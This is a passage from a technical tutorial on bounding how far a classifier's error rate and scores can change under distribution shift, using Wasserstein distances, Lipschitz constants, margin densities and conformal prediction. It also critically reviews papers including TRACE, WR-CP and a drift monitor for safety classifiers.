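To limit a rise, the density must be at most C only between t and t + √(2·L·W1(P, Q)/C), which in the example is between 0 and 2.11. A cluster of very confident predictions above that range does not affect the bound, because crossing t from there takes more movement than the shift allows.

ReLU networks can give many inputs the same margin. The network in the running example gives a margin of 0 to every input with x1 and x2 both negative. If 5% of inputs lie in that quadrant, P_m has at least 5% of its probability at exactly 0, and no finite C describes it. These inputs already count towards the share with m ≤ 0, so they don't affect a bound on how far that share can rise. They do affect a bound on how far it can fall, because a small shift can make some of their margins positive. For example, an input at (−0.001, −1) needs to move only slightly to the right.

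A density can also grow without limit near a value even if there is no such block there. If it grows like 1/√|m − t| near the threshold, Gaunt and Li's results replace the square root of W1 with its cube root, so the guarantee improves even more slowly as the shift gets smaller.

#### Using the margins themselves

The proof also works without a density. If we know P's margins, we can compute the largest possible rise directly:

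1. Set a budget of L·W1(P, Q).
2. Sort the margins above t from smallest to largest.
3. Move them down to t in that order. For n equally likely inputs, moving margin m_i uses (m_i − t)/n of the budget.
4. Stop when the budget runs out, counting the last input as a fraction if necessary. The share moved is the largest possible rise.

Moving the inputs closest to the threshold first brings the largest possible share of inputs to it within the budget, so no score distribution within the permitted distance can put a larger share there. With margins of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and a budget of 2.24, the first two inputs use 0.25 and 0.75. The remaining 1.24 is enough to move 99% of the third, so at most 75% of the inputs can reach the threshold. Sampling error in the margins from a finite test set needs a separate allowance.

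### When no input moves far

If the worst-case transport distance is ε, some plan moves no input further than ε. The margins in each pair then differ by at most L·ε. An input from Q with m(y) ≤ t must have a partner from P with m(x) ≤ t + L·ε, so

Q(m ≤ t) ≤ P(m ≤ t + L·ε).

In the other direction, Q(m ≤ t) is at least P(m ≤ t − L·ε). If the density of m is at most C, the rate changes by at most C·L·ε. This bound is proportional to ε rather than to its square root.

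| Known limit on the shift | L = 2.24 | L = 8.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement: W1(P, Q) = 0.1 | 21 points | 41 points |
| Largest movement: W-infinity = 0.1 | 2.2 points | 8.5 points |

The limits differ so much because some inputs can move much further than the average of 0.1. In the case that attains 21 points, 79% of the inputs stay still and some of the others move by as much as 0.95. W1(P, Q) alone would give a limit of 2.2 points only if it were about 0.0011, roughly 90 times smaller.

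A single outlier can ruin the W-infinity limit, so it helps to set the outliers aside. Suppose a share ρ of the mass may move anywhere and the rest moves at most ε. The same argument gives

Q(m ≤ t) ≤ P(m ≤ t + L·ε) + ρ.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove a bound of this form for any score with a known Lipschitz constant. Setting ρ = 0 recovers the W-infinity bound. Setting ε = 0 gives a bound in terms of total variation distance, the smallest share of mass that must move. This version needs no Lipschitz constant, but it is useless if sensor noise moves every input by 0.001, because ρ can then be 1.

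The inequality with two thresholds is another special case. By Markov's inequality, a shift of size W1(P, Q) moves at most a share W1(P, Q)/ε of the mass further than ε. Using this share as ρ, and writing a for L·ε, gives the earlier formula. Knowing the actual ρ is often much better, as the slide and the throw show. In both, the share of inputs in class 2 rises from zero to 25%:

| | Limit from W1(P, Q) = 1 | Limit from W-infinity | Limit from ε and ρ |
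|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 75% | 25% (ε = 1) | 25% (ε = 1, ρ = 0) |
| Throw | 75% | 100% (ε = 4) | 25% (ε = 0, ρ = 1/4) |

Aolaritei and colleagues also show that the mixed limit is exact if all we know is how far the scores can move. They construct the worst case by shifting every score by the permitted distance and then moving a share ρ across the threshold. A shift in the inputs may not be able to produce this case. In the running network, for example, no movement of an input with negative x1 changes the margin at a rate of √5.

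Aolaritei and colleagues apply this to conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The method gives each label a score, which is higher when the label fits the model worse, and keeps the labels that score below a threshold. To include the true label 95% of the time, it sets the threshold near the 95% quantile of the true labels' scores on a calibration set. If a fraction ρ = 2% of the mass may move anywhere and the rest moves at most ε, the safe threshold is the 97% quantile plus L·ε. Once ρ reaches 5%, no finite threshold is safe in general, because inputs that have moved arbitrarily far could account for all the permitted misses. For ρ = 0, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also adds an allowance for the limited size of the calibration set.

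### Averaging slopes along the paths

A global constant charges every movement at the steepest slope anywhere. We can charge each one at the slopes it meets instead. On the straight line from x to y, let g(x, y) be the average gradient norm over the whole segment. As a point moves along the segment, the margin changes at a rate of at most the gradient norm there, so

|m(y) − m(x)| ≤ ‖y − x‖ · g(x, y).

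Averaging over the pairs of any transport plan gives

W1(P_m, Q_m) ≤ the average of ‖y − x‖ · g(x, y).

For the plan with the smallest average distance, dividing the right-hand side by W1(P, Q) gives a constant, L_path. This is an average of gradient norms along the paths, with longer movements weighted more heavily. L_path is at most L. It can replace L in the bounds on the mean, the area and the rate that use W1(P, Q), but not in the W-infinity bound, because that bound has to hold for every pair and L_path is only an average.

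In the throw, one block moves from (1, 1) to (−3, 1). The gradient norm is √5 for the first quarter of the path and 1 for the rest, so it averages 1.31. The block holds a quarter of the mass and moves 4 steps, so L_path is also 1.31. The budget in the sorting method falls from 2.24 to 1.31, which lowers the limit on the share in class 2 from 75% to 56%.

The true distance between the score distributions is 0.5. The remaining difference arises because the gradient norm measures the slope in the steepest direction, and the inputs move in a different direction. Along their path, the margin falls by 2 per step at first and then stays constant. Using these slopes instead of the gradient norm gives exactly 0.5.

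If we have both endpoints of a path, subtracting their margins is simpler than averaging slopes along the path. The path version is more useful for inputs not yet seen, when we know the shift will stay within certain regions and we have a proven slope limit for each. It also shows which part of a shift makes L·W1(P, Q) large.

#### Why the end points are not enough

For example, a margin on a single input x could equal −5 for x below 0, rise linearly to 5 at x = 1, and then stay at 5. If x moves from −0.5 to 1.5, the gradient is zero at both ends, but the margin changes by 10. The slope is 10 on half of the path and 0 on the other half, so the average slope is 5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct change.

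Hein and Andriushchenko's ideal classifier is nearly flat except at sharp transitions. Its gradients at inputs from P and Q can all be small, even when the paths between those inputs cross a steep region with almost no data in it.

Averaging the gradient norms at the two endpoints also fails to bound the margin change in the network from the running example. From (−0.1, 1) to (1.9, 1), the margin rises from −1 to 2.8, a change of 3.8. The gradient norms at the endpoints are 1 and √5, and their average times the distance is only 3.24. Averaging the gradient norm over the whole path and multiplying by the distance gives 4.35, which is a valid bound.

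*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) uses a high quantile of sampled gradient norms in place of L and states that its bound holds only if this quantile is at least the true Lipschitz constant. If fewer than 1% of the held-out inputs lie on the steep part of the margin in the example above, the 0.99 quantile is zero.

Sampling random points along each path gives an unbiased estimate of the path average but no guarantee, because the sample can miss a narrow, steep stretch. To prove a bound, we need an upper limit on the slope for every part of the path, such as the regional bounds we can compute from the weights.

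### From scores to accuracy

All these inequalities concern scores. Accuracy also depends on the correct labels, which can change even if no input moves. If P and Q have the same inputs but every label in a two-class task is reversed in Q, W1(P, Q) is zero, but a classifier with 0% error on P has 100% error on Q.

Covariate shift rules this out by requiring each input to have the same label probabilities under P and Q. But an input can still move to a point where a different label is correct. Suppose a classifier always predicts class 1 with the same score, P contains only inputs from class 1, and Q contains only inputs from class 2. The relationship between inputs and labels is the same under both distributions, and L is zero, but the error rate rises from 0% to 100%.

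The same example is a problem for Anjidani and colleagues' covariate-shift term. They assume that the loss has a Lipschitz constant in the input when the label is fixed, and conclude that the mean loss changes by at most that constant times W1. For a classifier that ignores its input, the constant is zero, so the bound implies that the mean loss cannot change. The conclusion holds if the expected loss given the input has that Lipschitz constant, but covariate shift alone does not ensure this.

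#### Adding a term for the labels

Chen and Xia handle the problem with a separate term for the labels. They match inputs from P with inputs from Q by a transport plan, then compare the label probabilities within each pair. Their bound is

error on Q ≤ error on P + (loss constant in the output) × L × input shift + (loss constant in the label) × label shift.

Here "error" means the mean loss, L is the constant of the model's output, and the label shift is the average distance between the two label distributions over all pairs. Comparing labels at different inputs avoids a gap in the usual definition, which compares them at the same input. If Q contains inputs that P never produces, P does not determine the label probabilities there, so the usual comparison is undefined. Chen and Xia prove that, with a small penalty on the plan's entropy to make the plan unique, their label shift is well defined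 even then.

The choice of output affects the bound as much as it did for margins. For cross-entropy with probabilities kept between 0.01 and 0.99, Chen and Xia's formula gives a loss constant of 100 with respect to the probability. In the running network, the probability's constant is at most 0.56, so with W1 = 0.1 the input term is 5.6. This bound is vacuous because the loss can't exceed 4.6. As a function of the margin, the loss has slope at most 1, and the input term is only 0.224.

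This theorem needs a Lipschitz loss, and the number of mistakes is not one, because it jumps at the decision boundary. To bound the error rate, we can combine the threshold argument with a limit on how quickly the labels vary. Let m now be the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, and suppose:

- covariate shift holds;
- the label probabilities at two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most K·d in total variation;
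- L limits the margin when the label stays fixed, and the density of P's margins is at most C.

For each pair in the best plan, we can draw the two labels so that they differ with probability at most K times the distance between the inputs. Averaged over all pairs, at most a share K·W1(P, Q) of the labels change. If every input kept its partner's label, the threshold bound would apply. Changing the remaining labels can add at most their own share, so

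error rate on Q ≤ error rate on P + √(2·C·L·W1(P, Q)) + K·W1(P, Q).

With K = 0.5 and the earlier numbers, the labels add 5 points to the 21.

No such K exists if the correct label changes abruptly, but a gap between the classes can be used instead. Suppose any two inputs with different labels, from P or Q, are at least a distance s apart. Then, by Markov's inequality, at most a fraction W1(P, Q)/s of the pairs have different labels, and this fraction replaces K·W1(P, Q). With s = 2, this term is again 5 points.

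If every input moves less than s, no label changes. An input from P that is classified correctly with a certified radius above ε is still classified correctly after moving by up to ε. Certified accuracy on P, counting only radii strictly above ε, is therefore a lower bound on ordinary accuracy under any such shift with W-infinity at most ε. This argument can use each input's own radius, so it doesn't need one constant for the whole input space.

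Xu and colleagues include the labels in the score. For a regression model h and a true relationship f, their score is the absolute residual, |h(x) − f(x)|. Their input term uses the Lipschitz constant of this residual, which depends on how quickly both h and f vary. A second term accounts for changes in f between the two distributions, and their final bound puts the sum of both terms under the square root.

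### Error rates within a class

A classifier's false-negative rate is the share of positive cases it labels negative, and its false-positive rate is the share of negative cases it labels positive. A limit on the shift of all inputs together does little to bound either rate if the class it is computed over is rare.

Suppose 1% of inputs are positive and each of them moves from (5, 1) to (−5, 1), while the negative inputs don't move. The average movement over all inputs is 0.1, but the running network's margin for every positive case falls from 9 to −1. The false-negative rate rises from 0% to 100%, while the overall error rate rises by 1 percentage point. In general, if a transport plan keeps every label, the average distance within a class can be as large as the overall average divided by the class's share, here 0.1/0.01 = 10.

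To bound the false-negative rate, we therefore need W1 or W-infinity between the positive inputs in P and those in Q, along with the density of margins among the positive inputs. The threshold inequalities then apply within that class. We need the same quantities for the negative inputs to bound the false-positive rate. Finding the distances requires either labelled examples from both distributions or a physical limit on how far inputs of each class can move, such as the known noise of a sensor.

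Bounds within each class do not require the covariate shift assumption, because the label is fixed. They also bound the overall error rate if we know how common each class is in Q. For example, if the error rate is at most 10% among positive cases and 2% among negative ones, the overall error rate is at most 2.08% when 1% of cases are positive, and 6% when half are.

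## Measuring the input shift and testing the bound on data

Every bound on score changes requires a value for the distance between the old input distribution P and the new one, Q. Sometimes we can get it from a specification. If an input consists of 100 sensor readings and none can drift by more than 0.01, no input moves further than √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, so W-infinity and W1(P, Q) are both at most 0.1. Otherwise we have to estimate the distance from samples of P and Q, which works poorly when the inputs have many dimensions. But if we have samples of Q, we can also run the classifier on them and check the scores directly, which often makes it unnecessary to measure the distance between inputs.

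### Estimating W1 from samples

Suppose we have n inputs from P and n from Q. The usual estimate of W1(P, Q) is the smallest average distance between paired inputs over all one-to-one matchings of the two samples. In one dimension, sorting both samples and pairing them in order gives the best matching. In higher dimensions, standard exact algorithms take time roughly proportional to n³.

The estimate tends to be too large. If P and Q are identical, the true distance is zero, but two independent samples still contain different points, so the estimate is positive. More generally, the estimate's average is never below the true distance. This follows from Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, because the function with Lipschitz constant 1 that best separates two particular samples has at least as large a difference in mean between them as the function that is best for P and Q.

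When inputs have many dimensions, the excess is large and hardly shrinks as n grows. Suppose we draw a million points uniformly from a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Balls of radius 2.1 around these points have a total volume of only 0.04, so at least 96% of the cube is further than 2.1 from every point. The estimated distance between two such sets of a million points therefore averages at least 2, although both sets come from the same distribution.

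For large d, the error falls as n^(−1/d). With d = 100, this factor is still 0.87 at a million samples, and halving the error takes 2^100 (about 10^30) times as much data. Real images fill only a small part of pixel space, so the error can fall faster than the number of pixels suggests. Xu and colleagues use a version of the rate in which d is an effective dimension, based on how many small balls it takes to cover nearly all of the data. If the effective dimension is 10, the factor is 0.25 at a million samples.

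Both Xu and colleagues and Anjidani and colleagues use the estimate and the triangle inequality to bound the true distance. W1(P, Q) is at most the estimate plus the distance from each distribution to its own sample. The two added terms shrink at the slow rate, and their constants depend on the unknown distributions, so we cannot calculate them from the data.

We can avoid these terms because the estimate is already too high on average, which leaves only its random variation to allow for. Replacing one sampled input changes the estimate by at most D/n, where D is the largest possible distance between two inputs. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent samples, we can say with 95% confidence that

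W1(P, Q) ≤ estimate + 1.73 · D/√n.

This holds in any number of dimensions. In the cube, D is 10, so with a million samples from each distribution the allowance is only 0.017. But the estimate is at least about 2 even when there is no shift, so the limit is valid but nearly useless.

We can measure a baseline distance between two samples of P, each the same size as the sample of Q. If the baseline is about as large as the distance from P's sample to Q's, that distance is no evidence of a shift. Subtracting the baseline from that distance gives a better estimate of W1(P, Q), but the result is no longer an upper limit.

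### Sinkhorn and kernel distances

Sinkhorn's algorithm is a faster substitute for exact matching. It lets each point send its mass to several destinations, and adds a penalty of strength ε that favours spread-out plans:

1. For every pair of points, compute exp(−cost/ε), where the cost is usually the distance or its square. Arrange these values in a matrix.
2. Rescale each row so that it adds up to 1/n.
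3. Rescale each column in the same way, which disturbs the rows slightly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both rows and columns add up correctly. The matrix is then the transport plan.

Each round takes time proportional to n² and runs well on a GPU. Anjidani and colleagues report that software libraries can handle tens of thousands of samples in seconds.

Because of the penalty, the transport cost from a sample to itself is positive. The "debiased" version subtracts half of this cost for each of the two samples. This estimate is more accurate but can fall below the true distance, so the argument that made the exact estimate safe no longer applies.

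The choice of transport cost also affects the bound. Anjidani and colleagues use the squared Euclidean distance, which gives an estimate of the average squared movement. In the slide from the first section, every block moves one step, so the average movement and the average squared movement are both 1. If each step is 0.1 long, the average movement is 0.1 but the average squared movement is 0.01, so a bound that uses the squared value as W1 is ten times too small. Taking the square root fixes this error, because the average movement never exceeds the square root of the average squared movement.

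Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the slow rate because its sampling error shrinks like 1/√n in any number of dimensions. It is the largest difference in means between the two input distributions over a family of smooth functions. A kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, defines this family. The change in mean loss is at most B times the MMD, where B measures how rough the expected loss is as a function of the input. But B is unknown and may be infinite. Anjidani and colleagues estimate it by fitting a kernel regression to observed losses, and they describe the result as a way to set the scale, not as a certified upper bound.

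### Keeping the distance and the constant in the same space

The distance between two images' pixel values is often a poor measure of how much the image has changed. Moving a photograph one pixel sideways can change thousands of values. Many researchers therefore measure the distance between a trained network's features instead, and the bound then needs a Lipschitz constant with respect to those same features.

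Under the slide, the inputs move a distance of 1. The first hidden unit of the running example's network doubles x1, so the features move a distance of 2. The margin's Lipschitz constant is √5 with respect to the inputs and √2 with respect to the features. Multiplying the input distance by the feature constant gives about 1.41, but the mean margin falls by 2, so this product is not a valid bound.

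| Constant | Distance | Claimed limit on the change in the mean margin | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, √5 | Inputs, 1 | 2.24 | Yes |
| Features, √2 | Features, 2 | 2.83 | Yes |
| Features, √2 | Inputs, 1 | 1.41 | No |
| Inputs, √5 | Features divided by 10, 0.2 | 0.45 | No |

The last row represents the common practice of normalising features before measuring distances. To use a feature distance with an input constant, we need a conversion factor c such that ‖x − y‖ is at most c times the distance between the features of x and y, for all inputs. Often no such factor exists. The running network gives (−1, −1) and (−5, −5) the same features, (0, 0), so their feature distance is zero and no c is large enough. Image networks discard much detail in the same way. The safe alternative is to use the classifier's own features with the constant of its head, as Chen and Xia do.

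### Comparing the scores directly

The samples of Q used to estimate W1(P, Q) also allow a simpler test: running the classifier on them and plotting the cumulative distribution of their margins. With 2,000 independent samples, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives 95% confidence that this curve is within about 0.03 of the true one at every point. The test needs no labels or Lipschitz constant, and the error bound does not depend on the input dimension.

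Suppose 80 of the 2,000 margins, or 4%, are at or below zero. The true share under Q is then at most about 7%. If we care only about this one threshold and chose it in advance, the binomial distribution gives a narrower range of about 3.2% to 5.0%. In the previous section's example, the square-root bound with W1(P, Q) = 0.1 gave an upper limit of 21% for this share.

The curve shows how often the classifier is unsure or picks another class, but not how often it is wrong, which we need labels to measure. With labels for the same 2,000 inputs, we can count the errors directly and estimate the error rate to within about 2 percentage points.

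A Lipschitz bound is still necessary if no inputs from Q exist yet, for example before a new camera is installed. It is also necessary if a guarantee must cover every shift up to a given size, because a sample describes only the distribution it came from. We can combine the two methods by measuring the margins on today's inputs and using the Lipschitz bound only for further shift. The bound then doesn't have to cover the shift that has already happened since training.

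### Monitoring a stream of scores

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applies the direct comparison to classifiers that flag harmful prompts sent to a language model. The monitor stores the first w scores (w = 100 or 200) as a reference, then keeps the latest w scores in a sliding window. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the two sets of scores exceeds a threshold.

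Windows this short can reveal only large changes. For two independent samples of 100 from the same distribution, chance produces a gap above 0.19 about 5% of the time. The monitor also repeats the comparison at every step, so a threshold with a 5% error rate per test would produce many false alarms over a long stream. Leong therefore ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest gap in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these 50 values. Only the few largest values determine this percentile, so the threshold is uncertain.

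The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four classifiers, five types of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With windows of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. These results are good, but the task was easy because the reference prompts were harmless and most of the shifted ones were harmful. As Leong points out, the experiment tests whether the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

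Ordinary variation in mixed production traffic made the false alarm rate 5.4 times higher unless the threshold had been recalibrated on representative traffic.

Betting tests can control false alarms over an unlimited stream. A betting test starts with a wealth of 1, bets at each step that the monitored statistic will differ from its normal mean, and raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy can expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%, however long the stream runs. This guarantee requires the exact normal mean, but Leong had only an estimate from 500 scores. A related test, the scan martingale, had false alarm rates of 0 to 1% on 200 streams without a shift for each classifier, compared with 2 to 9.5% for the sliding window. These measured rates are also not proven limits.

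#### Where recovery failed

After an alarm, Leong's system reweights old labelled examples to restore the coverage of its conformal prediction sets. Coverage is the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the true label. An example gets more weight if its input is more common under Q than under P, so the weighted examples resemble the new data. Reweighting restores coverage under covariate shift if the weights are the exact density ratio.

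The system estimates the ratio by training a logistic regression on the classifier's internal embeddings to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If there are as many old inputs as new ones, and the regression estimates that an input is new with probability s, the estimated ratio is s/(1 − s). For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the two groups perfectly. Every old example then had a ratio near zero, and the software raised all of these ratios to the same minimum weight. Weighting every example equally is the same as not weighting them, so the reweighting had no effect even though the system appeared to adapt.

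If there are more dimensions than samples, a linear boundary can perfectly separate almost any two groups of points, even two samples from one distribution with no shift between them. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis raised coverage by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong measured this improvement only for a shift over time, not for the other four types of shift.

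### Training for stable score distributions

Xu and colleagues also reweight old examples, but their regression method, WR-CP, trains the model so that less correction is needed. The training data come from several sources, such as ten road segments, and the test data are an unknown mixture of the same sources. The score is the absolute prediction error, so the prediction set contains every value within a threshold of the prediction.

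WR-CP's training loss adds a penalty to the ordinary prediction error. For each source, WR-CP reweights the scores of the calibration examples to match that source's inputs, then computes the Wasserstein distance to the source's actual scores. The parameter β sets the weight of these distances in the loss. Since scores are one-dimensional, each distance is the area between two cumulative distribution curves. The Lipschitz constants in the paper's theory motivate the penalty, but the algorithm does not need to compute them.

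The experiments used six datasets on traffic speeds, the spread of influenza-like illness and the noise of aircraft wings. Across coverage targets from 10% to 90%, actual coverage differed from the target by 3.2 percentage points on average. The prediction sets were 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method that guarantees coverage for every mixture. Ordinary conformal prediction gave even smaller sets, but its coverage was less reliable. The penalty makes predictions less accurate, which widens the sets.

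The 3.2 points are a measured average. Xu and colleagues also prove that coverage can fall below the target by at most the largest shortfall at any single source, provided the test data are a mixture of the training sources and the weights are exact. When they set the worst-case method to the same guaranteed level, WR-CP's sets were on average 26.9% smaller than that method's, though larger on the wing-noise data and about the same size on the Seattle traffic data.

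Reweighting had problems here too. On the Seattle data, it increased the distance between the score distributions. The change in the inputs had partly cancelled a change in the relationship between inputs and targets, so correcting only the inputs left more of the other change uncancelled. The density estimates were also poor on the wing-noise data, which had five features and only 500 calibration examples.

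Xu and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance to total variation because it reflects where two score distributions differ. In their example, the old scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One shift moves 5% of the scores by 0.05 near the top of the range, and another moves 4% of them from the top to the bottom. Total variation is 0.05 for the first shift and 0.04 for the second, while the Wasserstein distances are 0.0025 and 0.0384. The second shift affects coverage at almost every threshold, so the Wasserstein distance is a better guide to the average coverage gap. It is a worse guide to the largest gap, which is 5 percentage points for the first shift and 4 for the second. In their experiments, the rank correlation with the average gap ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 for the Wasserstein distance and from 0.37 to 0.88 for total variation.

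### TRACE: a bound used as a ranking score

TRACE addresses a different problem. Suppose a hospital has a model f, trained on scans from P, and a candidate replacement g, trained on scans from Q. It wants to know how much the mean loss on P would change if g replaced f. Anjidani and colleagues split this change into five steps, and the triangle inequality bounds it by the sum of their sizes:

| Step | What changes | Limit or estimate |
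|---|---|---|
| 1 | From f's loss on P to its loss on the training sample from P | Gap between training and held-out loss |
| 2 | From f's loss on that sample to its loss on the sample from Q | Constant of f's loss × distance between the samples, plus an allowance for random labels |
| 3 | From f's loss on the sample from Q to g's | √2 × average distance between the two models' logits |
| 4 | From g's loss on the sample from Q to its loss on Q | Gap between training and held-out loss |
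| 5 | From g's loss on Q to its loss on P | Constant of g's loss × W1(P, Q) |

The paper combines steps 2 and 3 into one term, which gives four terms. A large third step suggests that retraining has changed the model a lot, while large second and fifth steps suggest that the inputs have shifted.

To estimate the bound, Anjidani and colleagues replace each Lipschitz constant with the 0.99 gradient quantile, computed here for the loss. They replace W1 with a debiased Sinkhorn distance between 2,048-dimensional feature vectors from a fixed ResNet-50, each scaled to length 1. A factor, 1 by default, converts feature distances to input distances.

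We can get a bound more directly by running both models on inputs from P. By the argument in step 3, the mean loss on P changes by at most √2 times the average distance between the models' logits on P. This bound requires no labels, no distance between distributions and no Lipschitz constant for either model. If we have labelled test data from P, we can measure the change itself. Anjidani and colleagues accept that measuring the change is straightforward and present TRACE mainly as a way to explain it.

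#### How the numbers compare with the actual changes

On two artificial tasks with two-dimensional inputs, Anjidani and colleagues compared the actual change in loss with a separate ranking score. This score is the average logit distance plus the product of the gradient quantile and the estimated distance, with the product rescaled to a size comparable with the first term. The rank correlation was 0.98 on one task and 0.82 on the other (0.76 with MMD). The full bound was far too large, at 34 to 131 times the actual change in the seven runs listed in the paper. In one run, it was 32.7 when the loss changed by 0.71. With two classes and logits clipped to between −10 and 10, the loss can never exceed about 20, so a bound of 32.7 is vacuous.

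The paper's formulas imply that the bound shrinks more slowly than the actual change when the shift is small, although the paper claims, based on a linear regression example, that they shrink at the same rate. In the formulas, the difference between the two models' weights and the change in loss are both proportional to the square of the shift, while the bound is proportional to the shift itself. With one input, a true weight of 1 and a regularisation strength of 1, halving the shift from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the bound but reduces the change in loss from 0.0097 to 0.0025, about a quarter of its former size.

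#### Choosing among model updates

The most practical test used DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. The existing model was trained on photographs, and 20 candidates were fine-tuned on sketches. An update counted as harmful if it raised the loss on photographs by more than a threshold. The gate score was the average logit distance plus the gradient quantile times the feature distance. The baseline used the models' highest softmax probabilities.

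The gate score had a rank correlation of 0.944 with the actual change, compared with −0.874 for the baseline. The minus sign appears to reflect only the direction of the baseline's scale, since the baseline also separated harmful from safe updates well. At a threshold of 0.13, AUROC, the share of harmful–safe pairs in which the harmful update gets the higher score, was 1.000 for the gate and 0.980 for the baseline. Of the 20 candidates, 11 (55%) were harmful, which gives 11 × 9 = 99 pairs, so the baseline misranked two. The two methods tied at the other two thresholds Anjidani and colleagues report.

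This experiment barely tests the Lipschitz part of TRACE. The feature distance was nearly the same for all 20 candidates, so the gate effectively depended on the logit distance alone, as Anjidani and colleagues note.

A second test was less favourable. The model learned to classify paintings from 50 new labelled examples per round, which one of two policies selected. One policy minimised the Sinkhorn distance to the photographs and the other minimised MMD. The table gives the average logit distance and the absolute change in the error rate on photographs, in percentage points:

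| Labelled paintings | Logit distance, Sinkhorn policy | Error change, Sinkhorn policy | Logit distance, MMD policy | Error change, MMD policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.2 | 5.8 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 48.9 | 8.7 | 39.1 | 3.7 |
| 150 | 47.0 | 6.8 | 55.0 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 45.4 | 5.7 | 53.5 | 4.4 |
| 250 | 44.7 | 5.1 | 66.6 | 4.5 |

Anjidani and colleagues interpret the rising logit distance as a hidden drawback of the MMD policy. But that policy changed the error rate less than the Sinkhorn policy did in every round, including the last three, when its logit distance was larger. The paper also reports a "bound ratio" of 5 to 9 for the Sinkhorn policy as evidence that the bound has the right scale. This ratio divides TRACE's ranking score by percentage points of error, so it does not compare a limit on the loss with a change in the loss. The ratio ranges from 12 to 30 for the MMD policy.

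The bound is not certified, because several of the quantities in it are not upper limits. The gradient quantile can be below the true constant, and the conversion factor of 1 is unproven. The Sinkhorn cost uses squared distances, so in the painting experiment it ranges from 0.0034 to 0.0182, while its square root ranges from 0.06 to 0.13. The allowances for sampling error also use a maximum loss that is too small. For two classes with logits clipped at ±10, the formula gives 10.7 instead of 20.

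Ranking updates requires less accuracy. A score that is wrong by a factor of 100 can still rank them well if the error is the same for every candidate, because it doesn't change their order. The DomainNet gate is evidence that logit distance can be useful for ranking, at least among similar candidates.

### Covering every shift up to a given size

A sample from one new distribution cannot show what happens under all the others within a given distance. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) addresses this for fairness audits, which might compare the share of creditworthy applicants that a model approves in two groups. It calculates the largest difference between the groups under any distribution within Wasserstein distance δ of the sample, assuming that labels and group membership stay fixed.

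The calculation resembles the sorting method for error rates:

1. Find each input's distance to the decision boundary.
2. List the inputs whose predictions would widen the difference between the groups if they changed. Changing one prediction counts for more in a smaller group. If the groups make up 10% and 90% of the cases, it counts nine times as much in the smaller one.
3. Move inputs to the boundary in order of the gain per unit of cost, until the budget runs out.

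The experiments measured shifts by the average squared distance the inputs moved, with a limit of δ² = 0.0001 (δ = 0.01). Moving 1% of the inputs by 0.1 each reaches this limit.

The method needs the true distance to the boundary or a lower bound on it. For neural networks, Ehyaei and colleagues suggest a Newton search, but it may stop at a boundary point that is not the nearest one. The audit would then overestimate the distance and understate the worst case. A certified radius never exceeds the true distance, so using one instead would keep the audit valid but make the result more pessimistic.

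The guarantee is harder to satisfy when one group is small. If no input can move further than δ, the worst-case difference exceeds the measured difference by at most the share of inputs within δ of the boundary divided by the smaller group's share. If 2% of inputs are that close and the smaller group makes up 10% of the cases, the bound is 20 percentage points above the measured difference.

The audit avoids the slow n^(−1/d) rate. To account for using a sample of N inputs, Ehyaei and colleagues increase the radius by only α/√N, where α depends on the number and range of the classifier's parameters and on the chosen confidence level. This is possible because the sample has to resemble P only in the respects that affect the worst-case difference for this family of classifiers. The guarantee also requires N to exceed α²/δ². With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, it applies only if α is below about 0.32.

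The main test used 10,000 support vector machines, each trained on a sample of 1,000 home-equity loan applications. For each machine, it compared the difference in the training sample, the worst-case difference around that sample, and the difference in the full dataset. The worst-case difference was usually above the full-dataset difference, as intended. Because the samples came from that same dataset, the test supports the method's allowance for sampling error but does not show how well the method handles a real shift.

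An earlier method gives a guarantee for accuracy without needing the network's Lipschitz constant. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, add random noise to every input before classifying it. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, they prove that accuracy changes by at most

erf(W1(P, Q) / (2√2 · σ)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. The distance counts only movements that keep the label, so each input takes its label with it.

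The proof starts with a single input that moves a distance r. The distributions of the noisy old and new inputs have total variation distance erf(r/(2√2σ)), and the probability of a correct answer cannot change by more than this for any network. This bound is concave in r, so by Jensen's inequality its average over all inputs is at most its value at the average distance.

The noise removes the difficulty with thresholds. Whether one prediction is correct can change abruptly, but the probability of a correct answer under noise has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 1.6 for σ = 0.25. The limit is therefore nearly proportional to W1(P, Q) for small shifts, unlike the square-root bound for the margin:

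| W1(P, Q) | Limit with noise, σ = 0.25 | Square-root limit, L = 2.24 and density 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 points | 6.7 points |
| 0.1 | 16 points | 21 points |
| 0.5 | 68 points | 47 points |

The first limit applies to the noisy classifier, which may be less accurate than the original and can give different answers for the same input. The noisy classifier needs only one noisy copy of the input per prediction, whereas randomized smoothing needs many to certify an individual input.

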